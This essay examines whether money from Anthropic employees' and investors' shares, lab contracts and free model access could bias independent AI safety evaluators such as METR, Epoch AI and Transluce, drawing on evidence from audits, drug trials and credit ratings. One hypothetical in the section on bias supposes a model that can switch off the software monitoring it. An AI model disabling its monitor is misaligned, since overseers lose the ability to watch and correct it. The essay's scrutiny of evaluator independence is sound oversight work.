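The engineer puts the shares in a donor-advised fund, perhaps at Daffy, one of the providers that Anthropic works with. Daffy becomes the legal owner and can sell the shares once the restrictions end. The public can read the rules of the matching scheme, which Rijo lists among the exhibits to Anthropic's filing, but can't see which employees have donated. American securities law does require founders who are directors or senior officers to report gifts of shares, but they don't have to name the charity.

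Next, the engineer recommends a recipient. Daffy has the final say, though providers rarely refuse a recommendation for an ordinary charity. If the engineer names an evaluator directly, Daffy's tax return will list the grant to that evaluator but not the engineer's name. The evaluator may learn the name unless the engineer chooses to stay anonymous.

An engineer with a demanding job may well prefer to let a grantmaker choose the recipients. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it set up separate funds for subjects such as AI safety and global health, and it invites donors to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. The engineer then chooses only the cause, and the grantmaker's staff choose which evaluator to fund. The grantmaker may publish the grant's amount and date, but it won't necessarily show how much of the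 money came from Anthropic's staff.

Finally, the evaluator lists the grantmaker as a funder. Readers of its report on Claude could not know that the $350 began as Anthropic stock, and the evaluator might not know either. But the engineer can no longer reward the evaluator for a gentle report or punish it for a harsh one, except by giving less to the grantmaker next time.

### How grantmakers and nonprofits are preparing

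Coefficient Giving expects to handle some of this money. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for that kind of work. Berger said the same month that Coefficient Giving "might grow a lot" but would probably not play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". He told Smith that he had basically no idea how much money would come, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

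Even a modest portion of this money would change where Coefficient Giving gets its funding. At $83 a share, the staff pledges and the match are worth about $66 billion. If the donors gave away 10% of that a year and a third of it went through Coefficient Giving, it would receive $2.2 billion a year from Anthropic's workforce, more than the $2 billion it expects to give away in 2026 from all sources.

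Charities with no role in AI are also preparing for the donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment to supply many more phones. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects more support for animal causes, but its director told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on one funder. These charities would suffer if Anthropic's shares fell, but nobody relies on them to judge whether Claude is safe.

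For AI safety groups, preparation also means protecting their reputation. In February, a staff member at Coefficient Giving urged organisations to expect more press attention and to start investing in "high-integrity conduct", according to Transformer. A director at SecureBio had argued earlier that if a lot of money was coming, an immediate donation would do more good than a later one. Donors independent of Anthropic could act on that argument by giving evaluators several years of funding before May 2027.

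### Could Anthropic's workforce become its evaluators' main funder?

The donors could outspend every other funder of some evaluators with 1% of the $66 billion from staff and the match. That 1% is $660 million, about nine times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision, has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become reviewers. A rule on financial interests would have to include expected donations to cover this conflict.

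Donations can have an effect even if no donor asks for a favourable report and every donor and researcher is sincere. People who work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company should build frontier models, so they will tend to admire evaluators who share that belief. With their donations, those evaluators could hire more people and publish more, while groups that want Anthropic to stop would grow more slowly. According to Transformer, groups whose work made Anthropic look responsible were well placed to receive the money, and campaigners such as PauseAI were not.

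The hope of a donation can also influence an evaluator before any money arrives. Until the restrictions on sales end, bad news about Claude would reduce the value of shares that the donors cannot sell, and an evaluator hoping for some of the proceeds would know this.

One counterargument is that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are too numerous and too divided to act as a bloc. If half of them together pledged the $23 billion in TechCrunch's estimate, the average pledge would be nearly $9 million. Many employees could then individually fund projects that their colleagues disliked. Some may fund Anthropic's critics, as Tallinn and Moskovitz have done.

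This reply addresses the fear of a coordinated campaign well, but it is weaker on the worry about shared beliefs. Anthropic chose its employees, they hear much the same arguments at work, and their wealth depends on the same share price. If most of them also rely on the same few grantmakers, their disagreements may have little effect on the final grants. The reply doesn't apply to the founders, because seven people, several of whom run the company, control pledges worth more than the staff's pledges and the match combined.

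Another reply is that, unlike FTX's grants, this money comes from lawfully earned shares, so an evaluator could keep it even if Anthropic collapsed. That makes the money safer to spend, but the hope of another donation could still affect the evaluator's work.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer he would be very enthusiastic if employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. An Anthropic engineer may recognise a useless safety test sooner than a foundation officer would, but the engineer could advise an evaluator on tests without also paying it. Wenar also warned that people who pay others to hold them accountable will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry has to answer to someone.

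### How far a refusal reaches

Some evaluators have limited this problem by refusing the money. METR, for example, takes none from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Refusal works well when donors give directly, but is much less effective when the money comes through a grantmaker.

A hypothetical grantmaker has $100 million a year for AI safety, $60 million of it from Anthropic's staff and $40 million from other donors. It wants to give $10 million to an evaluator that refuses money from Anthropic's staff. The grantmaker can pay the whole grant out of the other donors' $40 million, and the evaluator can truthfully say it has kept to its rule.

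Without the $60 million from Anthropic's staff, the grantmaker would have had only $40 million. If it had divided that in the same proportions, the evaluator would have received $4 million instead of $10 million. The remaining $6 million is available only because the staff's money now pays for grants that the other donors would otherwise have covered. If Anthropic's share price halved and the staff's donations halved with it, the grantmaker's budget would fall to $70 million and the evaluator's grant to $7 million, even though the evaluator had never accepted money from the staff.

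To protect the evaluator fully, the grantmaker would have to keep a separate fund for evaluation, take no money for it from people who own lab shares, and set the fund's size independently of the rest of the budget. It would also have to ask donors, including those who give through donor-advised funds, where their money came from.

Even this would not stop a grantmaker from trying to please future donors. If Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy compete for the same Anthropic employees, each has some reason to avoid grants that those employees would find hostile. An evaluator's rules can't prevent that, because the grantmaker decides before offering the evaluator anything. Outsiders could spot it more easily if grantmakers published their reasons for rejecting applications, with the applicants' consent.

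Coefficient Giving would have particular trouble setting up a separate fund, because its main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, may still pay for grants out of Anthropic shares. It would need new donors whose wealth came from elsewhere.

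## Evaluators' rules on whose money they accept

In 2025, METR would accept gifts from lab employees as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now bans donations from all employees of frontier companies. The ban was on its donation page, titled *METR*, by 25 August 2026. Three months later, Anthropic's listing made many of those employees much richer.

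The old limit was loose enough to let an evaluator get 40% of its budget from Anthropic's staff, even though it would have had to lay people off if those donors stopped giving. The ban also has a drawback, because METR competes with the labs for researchers and must now find the money for their salaries elsewhere.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR has taken no money from AI companies, though it states this as a fact about its past and not as a rule. It does have a standing rule against accepting gifts from the companies' employees. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which helps regulate the companies and has no obvious reason to want lenient findings.

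The employee rule bans gifts made "by or at the direction of" frontier company employees, so it also covers grants that employees recommend from donor-advised funds.

The rule is harder to apply when METR can't see who is giving. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it directs most donors to an online platform that passes their gifts on in batches. Gifts from donor-advised funds can also be anonymous. METR therefore relies partly on lab employees to read and follow the notice. The wording also doesn't cover former employees, who may still own many shares, or investors who never worked at a lab.

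METR accepts free use of the labs' models in the form of tokens, the units of text by which the labs measure and charge for use. METR calls the amount "significant" but doesn't publish what it is worth. If METR would otherwise have bought the tokens, $1 million worth of them helps it about as much as a $1 million grant.

Free model access threatens METR's independence more when the models are unreleased. If a lab withdrew free use of its released models, METR could pay for them, and with its present budget it probably would, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace for their evaluation there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

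METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in each report on a company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one such report, in which METR acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies and confirmed that it worked out of Constellation, a Berkeley office that also hosts lab staff.

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits METR for being candid but argues that disclosure can't fix ties this close. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. The comparison is fair for any METR employee with a tie like that. It doesn't show that METR as a whole should withdraw, because the note doesn't give the number of people involved or show whether they worked on the assessment. Readers could judge this better if METR stated, without names,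 how many of a report's authors had close ties to the lab being assessed.

### A checklist for conflicts of interest

METR also fills in a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The forum's standard, AEF-1, lists the conflicts of interest that evaluators should avoid or disclose. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's organisations share board members, former employers and effective altruist donors.

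One of its questions is whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the lab or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator could truthfully answer "no" the day after leaving the lab, or while waiting for a job offer from it. For a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR correctly answered "no" even though one of the people working on it was talking to Anthropic about a job.

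Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks, which the checklist did not cover, from disclosures METR made under its broader promise. But disclosure did not remove the person from the assessment, and they had an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could copy that rule and add a question about job talks in one sentence.

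### METR's donors, traced one step back

METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By August it had commitments of $71 million, nearly five times as much, for work that includes investigating AI incidents and tracking whether AI has begun to improve itself. An evaluator with several years of costs covered can afford to lose a donor, which probably protects its independence more than most written rules do.

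METR names many of its donors but doesn't say how much each gave. The table traces the donors whose money has a known connection to a lab or comes from a pool.

| Donor to METR | Where the money comes from | Known link to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, in METR's case | Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021 and 2022 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt | Schmidt invested in Anthropic and Mistral |
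| Individuals at Jane Street | Their own wealth | The firm bought Anthropic shares in 2024; the individuals' holdings are not public |
| Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds | Many donors | Could include lab employees |
| Effektiv Spenden's pooled funds | Many donors, mostly in Germany | Could include lab employees |
| The Audacious Project | A group of donors that the project brings together | METR does not list them |
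| AI Security Institute | The British government | No shares; it relies on the labs for access |

METR's named donors also include rich individuals and foundations from the technology industry, including Dylan Field, co-founder of the design software company Figma, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. People like them often own shares in young companies, but METR publishes nothing about what its donors own. The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation probably own some Alphabet and Microsoft shares, as most large foundations do.

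Tallinn and Schmidt are the clearest cases, since both bought Anthropic shares directly. METR's rules allow it to accept donations from both. The rules prohibit a donation of even $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic, but allow millions from an early investor whose shares are worth far more than the engineer's.

One reason to treat employees more strictly is that METR may need the engineer to answer its questions during an assessment, and a gift could change how both of them behave. An outside investor with a small stake has no such role. But this reason justifies a ban only on gifts from the people METR deals with, which is close to METR's previous rule. If the aim is to exclude people who would lose money from a harsh report, a large shareholder is at least as worrying as an engineer.

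### How other evaluators handle money

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models and also tests them, accepts money from AI developers' employees, which METR bans. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%. METR's old limit of half would have allowed this. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and has carried out no paid evaluations, although its policy permits both.

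The table compares its rules with those of four other groups that test models and those of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies.

| Organisation | Who pays | What it publishes about its money | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a European AI Office contract | Names of many donors, without amounts | Gifts from frontier company employees; has taken no lab money |
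| Transluce | Donors, including lab employees | Share of yearly revenue from labs and their employees | Funding that gives a funder editorial control |
| Epoch AI | Donors, plus paid work for labs and others | Donors of $70,000 or more, usually with amounts; clients, without amounts | Prefers not to take work without editorial independence |
| Apollo Research | Clients, investors and some grants | A summary of its rules | Fees that depend on results; other grants or investments from those it evaluates |
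| AI Now Institute | Foundations | Its ban on corporate money | Corporate money |
| AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Government budgets | No general ban on working with labs |

AI Now can refuse corporate money without much harm to its research, because it mostly studies companies from outside. It doesn't need to test models before release, so it doesn't need a lab's permission. That freedom is valuable, but without access to unreleased models, AI Now can't tell the public whether one would help someone attack a computer network.

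The AI Security Institute tests unreleased models and doesn't depend on donors, but it is politically vulnerable. It belongs to a government department that has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so a minister could have reasons to dislike a harsh report. Although the institute is publicly funded, Anthropic is among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research grant programme the institute runs.

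Transluce's policy is the most precise about employees. Transluce recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a lab, including one held through a spouse or dependent, from testing that lab's models. It also treats the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, which is sensible because the foundation controls OpenAI. However, it counts donors as employees only if they worked at a lab when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in January and donated the proceeds of Anthropic shares in February would not be counted in the percentage.

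Publishing that 32% of an evaluator's income comes from Anthropic's staff lets readers judge the risk, which METR's list of names doesn't. But readers still have very little evidence for deciding how far to discount a favourable report on Claude.

Epoch AI publishes the most detail. Its list of donations shows $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 and about $2.2 million from all other donors whose amounts it gives. Coefficient Giving has therefore supplied about 96% of the listed money, some of which may cover future years. The list dates the $4.13 million grant to April 2024, so that grant is separate from the $8.5 million of April 2025. Other donors include Tallinn and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund focused on AI.

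Epoch's clients are more varied than its donors. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have paid it or worked with it under contract, as have the British government and METR, which hired it in 2025 to help build a software engineering benchmark. Anthropic had a small pilot with it in 2024. One of these contracts led to Epoch's most damaging conflict of interest, even though no single lab seems likely to dominate this income and a lab that suspected Epoch of favouring a rival could complain publicly.

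### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch paid mathematicians to write them and kept nearly all of them secret, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve the problems. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a note to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, so for six weeks readers had treated FrontierMath as a test with no ties to any of the labs whose models it tested.

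Few people noticed the note until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. The post said that many of the problem writers hadn't known who was paying. Some might have refused the work or asked for different terms if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI's promise not to train its models on them was only verbal.

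There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. But it could have gained an advantage without breaking it, because engineers who know what kinds of problems are on a test can prepare a model for them without showing it the questions. Other labs did not have that opportunity, and nobody outside OpenAI could check how much it had used the problems.

Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch set aside 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much worse on those 50 than on the rest, that would suggest it had learned from the solutions. This made the test more trustworthy, but OpenAI still had an advantage over other labs because it could study the questions.

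When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result from the previous December. OpenAI had tested a different model, using more computing power and an earlier version of the problem set. The difference is a good argument for letting evaluators run their own tests on released models, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, so OpenAI was no longer the benchmark's only known funder. In December 2025, Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of problems that mathematicians have not solved, so labs can't train models on the solutions.

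OpenAI remained a client of Epoch AI, paying in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for a verifier that checks proposed answers to the open problems. Epoch lists both contracts and has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. That commitment covers what went wrong in 2024, as long as Epoch refuses any contract that would prevent it from making these disclosures.

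A ban on lab money would also have prevented the episode, but the benchmark might have been smaller or come later. The secrecy did more harm than the payment. If Epoch had announced in November that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, readers could have discounted o3's score at once, and contributors could have decided whether to take part.

### Anthropic's criteria and its contract with Accenture

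Labs also have rules about evaluators' independence. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence. They should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This goes further than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which bans financial interests, because an evaluator can own no shares and still need the lab's money or tools.

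Anthropic wrote the criteria for embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. It said it was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

Accenture is the hardest of these evaluators to fit to the criteria. In Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the team that tests models and their safeguards.

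Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. When it announced this, the company said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither arrangement existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture already had more people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than any other customer.

In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to sell Claude-based services to large firms, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt the group's sales, and Accenture would share the loss.

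Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic for survival. Even if Anthropic spent its whole $1 billion on Accenture's evaluators, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Losing the contract would hurt Accenture less than losing a main donor would hurt a small nonprofit. But Faculty is much smaller, and its managers would notice the loss of $200 million a year even if Accenture's shareholders barely did.

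American audit rules would probably forbid this arrangement. They bar most direct business relationships between an auditor and its client, and a joint business built around the client's main product would be very hard to defend. An auditor may still buy a client's products in the ordinary way, so Accenture's use of Claude Code might be acceptable.

Anthropic deserves some credit for saying openly that its own arrangement is second best. Its excuse is partly true, because the AI Safety Fund is only a small pool and government institutes don't have staff stationed inside every lab. But Anthropic could still have chosen a firm that doesn't sell its products, or let someone else choose.

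Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that many small evaluators risk becoming directly dependent on AI companies for money, and that regular contracts with one company can compromise them even if they own no shares. An evaluator with ten staff could not take $200 million a year from Anthropic and remain meaningfully independent.

Bank supervision is a possible model for funding evaluators. In an essay that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside banks. American national banks pay for their own supervision through fees, but the regulator sets the fees and picks the examiners, so a bank can't hire a gentler examiner or withhold payment after a bad report. Labs could pay for evaluation on similar terms, without donors, if a public body collected the money and assigned the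 evaluators.

### Money and favours outside the rules

Most of these rules cover only money, so they don't apply to free tokens, desks and equipment. Transluce comes closest to covering them because it discloses free computing resources in any research that uses them, but neither Transluce nor METR puts a price on what it receives. For released models, they could easily calculate one by multiplying the tokens used by the price ordinary customers pay. Anthropic's ban on operational dependence could also cover this support, but Anthropic hasn't explained how much free use of Claude would make an evaluator dependent on it.

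Evaluators can follow their funding rules and still receive labs' money through pass-through grants. Apollo refuses grants from the labs it evaluates, but it has one from the AI Safety Fund, which several labs paid into. This didn't break Apollo's rule because the Frontier Model Forum made the grant, and Apollo doesn't evaluate the Forum.

METR's rule has a similar limit, since lab employees can still give to a pooled fund that supports METR. Funding through intermediaries can amount to millions of dollars, as did the money that reportedly reached METR through RAND. METR could ask pooled funds to leave out lab employees' money, or to report what share of each grant came from it.

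None of the published rules requires donors to disclose what they own. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for letting an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Tallinn, for example, can give METR money without either of them having to disclose that he invested in Anthropic. AEF-1 does require an evaluator to disclose any equity that a lab or its competitor holds in the evaluator. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has its shares, Goodfire must disclose them under this rule.

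Evaluators can own lab shares as well. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, for the same reason as Tallinn, while Transluce owns no assets directly tied to an AI developer's value. Epoch can't recuse itself from its own benchmarks the way Apollo can recuse an employee who owns lab shares, so Epoch would do better to hold a broad index fund or publish the list of its stocks.

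An evaluator could require any donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of its yearly budget to state whether shares in any one lab make up more than a tenth of the donor's wealth or endowment. The evaluator would publish the answer beside the donor's name. This rule would be narrower than a ban on all donors with lab shares, which would exclude most large foundations. Coefficient Giving would have to make this disclosure to Epoch, both for itself and for the donors whose money it directs.

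## Do donors who own lab shares bias evaluators? Arguments and evidence from other fields

Rules about donors' holdings are worthwhile only if a donor's shares can change what an evaluator writes. Nobody has measured this in AI, which has only a handful of evaluators. Economists and medical researchers have studied similar ties in pollution control, drug trials and credit ratings, and have usually found some bias.

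### The argument against taking the money

Suppose a donor holds half their wealth in one lab's shares and pays a fifth of an evaluator's budget. The evaluator finds that the lab's new model can sometimes switch off the software that monitors it. A blunt report could delay the model's release and lower the share price, and everyone at the evaluator knows the donor would lose money. Even if the donor says nothing, the evaluator's director might ask for another week of checks before publishing, but would have published a reassuring result at once.

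The donor's good intentions don't remove this pressure, because until the report comes out, the evaluator can't easily tell a donor who would be horrified by a softened report from one who would quietly end the grant over a critical one. The pressure also leaves no evidence, since nobody gave an instruction and the person who softened a sentence may believe they were being fair.

Donors also influence which evaluators exist. Investors, like Anthropic's staff, may prefer evaluators who share the lab's outlook. Over several years, this could shift the whole field toward that outlook, even if no one changes a finding.

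### The argument for taking it

A donor like Tallinn, who invested in labs because he feared what they might build, wants to hear bad news while there is still time to act on it. Such a donor has more reason to drop an evaluator for missing a danger than for reporting one.

Such a donor can also pay for work that has no buyer. A lab will pay for a test that helps it release a product, but it has little reason to pay for research that might show its whole approach to safety is unsound. The public would benefit from that research but has no easy way to commission it.

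Finally, a shareholder has a say in what the lab does. An early investor can call the founders and ask them to give an evaluator better access, which an ordinary donor can't do.

The argument about voice is the weakest of these. A donor can have a large conflict of interest because much of their wealth is in a lab, yet own too little of the lab to have much voice in it. Moskovitz and Tuna's small stake in Anthropic would give them very little say, however much of their charitable money is in it. The argument about work with no buyer is much stronger, and it applies even if the donor owns no shares.

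### What the evaluator stands to lose

A small calculation shows where the two sides disagree. The evaluator's expected loss from publishing a harsh report is

expected loss = yearly budget × donor's share of it × added chance that the donor leaves.

If an evaluator has a budget of $30 million, a donor provides 20% of it, and a harsh report raises the chance that the donor leaves from 5% to 15%, the expected loss from the report is $0.6 million, or 2% of the budget. The calculation uses only the increase of 10 percentage points, because the donor might have left anyway.

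An evaluator knows its budget and the donor's share, but it can only guess at the added chance that the donor leaves after a harsh report, so that assumption matters most. At 1% the expected loss is $60,000, and at 50% it is $3 million. For a donor who values candour, the added chance could be negative. If a harsh report made the donor 5 percentage points less likely to leave, it would be worth $300,000 to the evaluator. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about the size and sign of this number.

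The evaluator also has a reputation for honesty to protect. Suppose the other donors, who give $24 million, would withdraw half of that if a softened report were exposed. The evaluator would lose $12 million, so softening the report to avoid an expected loss of $0.6 million makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. The table repeats the calculation for larger donors, keeping the $30 million budget and the 10% chance.

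| Donor's share of the budget | Expected loss from a harsh report | Loss if softening comes to light | Chance of exposure above which softening doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.6 million | $12 million | 5% |
| 50% | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | 20% |
| 80% | $2.4 million | $3 million | 80% |

A bigger donor makes the problem worse because the evaluator has more to lose from offending that donor and less to lose from disappointing everyone else. Epoch AI relies on Coefficient Giving even more than the evaluator in the bottom row relies on its big donor, though Epoch AI also has paying clients. The table assumes that the big donor would keep giving after an exposure. A donor who cared about honesty would leave too, and the evaluator in the bottom row would then lose most of its income.

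Reputation protects some kinds of finding better than others. Someone may repeat a test and notice that an evaluator misreported a score, but hardly anyone outside could tell if it stopped looking for a dangerous ability after two weeks when it should have taken four. The chance of exposure in that case may be well below 5%. The calculation also leaves out unconscious bias, which doesn't depend on anyone weighing the risk of exposure.

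### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked strict: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

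Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. Plants in the control group hired auditors as before. For the other plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

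Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. This counts against relying mainly on the good character of evaluators' staff, because only the firms' incentives differed between the groups.

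Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with repeat visits. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe an auditor assigned by the regulator.

A plant that picks and pays its auditor is much more like Anthropic paying Accenture than like Tallinn giving money to METR. A donor who owns lab shares is a less direct link, since the lab can't reward the evaluator through the donor. The size of the effect in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to the effect such a donor would have. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than checking a judgement about whether a model is hiding its aims.

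One result supports donor funding. Plants in the control group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than proper sampling would have cost, so auditors often can't have taken all the readings. The researchers paid 45,000. An evaluator with generous donors can afford to test properly, while one that competes for labs' contracts on price may not be able to.

### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has far more evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared trials sponsored by a product's manufacturer with other trials. The manufacturer-sponsored trials reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

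Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the gap. The manufacturers' trials were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, which is a good reason to read an evaluator's data as well as its summary.

Nonprofit-funded trials are a closer match for donor-funded evaluators. HealthDay's *For-Profit Funding May Bias Clinical Trials* describes a study of heart trials published in three leading journals between 2000 and 2005. Of the 104 trials funded only by nonprofits, 49% favoured the newer treatment, compared with 67.2% of the 137 funded only by companies.

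A later study of more than 500 registered drug trials found a smaller gap. Results were positive in 85% of trials funded mainly by industry, 72% of those in the nonprofit group and 50% of those funded by governments, according to Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*. But half of the trials in the nonprofit group had also received industry money, as NEJM Clinician noted, which may be why the group's results fell in between. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* similarly found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding.

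None of these comparisons proves that the money caused the difference, since companies may test more promising drugs or pick weaker drugs to compare them with. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by looking at trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial.

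Most of this gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

A drug's manufacturer has far more at stake in a trial than most donors have in one evaluation, so the 49% probably doesn't carry over to AI, but the mechanism might. An evaluator could report every test truthfully and still mislead readers by publishing reassuring results quickly and reporting unfavorable ones only in a private memo to the lab. If the evaluator announced in advance what it would test and what would count as a bad result, readers could see which reports were missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on labs, also suggests registering tests beforehand.

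### Gifts to nonprofits

Manufacturers and polluting plants paid for the work that could hurt them, but donors usually give an organisation general support and ask for nothing specific in return. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied such gifts from the charitable foundations of large American companies.

American agencies must invite public comments on most new rules before finalising them. Bertrand and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from companies' foundations to nonprofits. In the year after receiving a grant, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor company also commented on. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than those it wrote at other times. When a recent grantee had commented too, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment.

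The gifts may have bought the comments. The paper describes a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence unclear. Alternatively, a company might fund nonprofits that already agree with it, so that they can afford to speak up. Bertrand and colleagues point out that this could still mislead officials, who don't know about the money and think the nonprofit is independent.

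The $0.6 million calculation measures only the fear of losing a grant, so it misses the more innocent explanation. If donors with lab shares mostly fund evaluators who already agree with them, published evaluations would lean towards the lab even if the added chance of being dropped were zero. The comparison is limited, though, because the donors here were the companies' own foundations, and because a comment on a proposed rule is easier to adjust than the result of a test that other people can repeat.

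### Moody's and its shareholders

The closest parallel to a donor who owns lab shares comes from credit ratings. Moody's, which rates how likely companies are to repay their bonds, went public in 2000. Over the next decade, two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Both also owned large stakes in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) compared Moody's ratings of 9,550 new bonds with those from its main rival, S&P. Moody's ratings were 0.467 notches more favourable for companies in which two of Moody's shareholders had invested heavily. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A2 to A1. A full notch saved the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest, so the difference was worth a little under $190,000 a year. When both agencies cut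 a rating by the same amount, Moody's did so 71 days later for these companies. It was no faster than S&P to raise their ratings.

Three findings count against the explanation that Berkshire simply picks good companies. Moody's did not favour the same companies before 2000, when Berkshire and Davis did not yet own Moody's shares. The gap also grew with the size and length of the shareholders' investments, and Moody's more generous ratings did not predict defaults any better.

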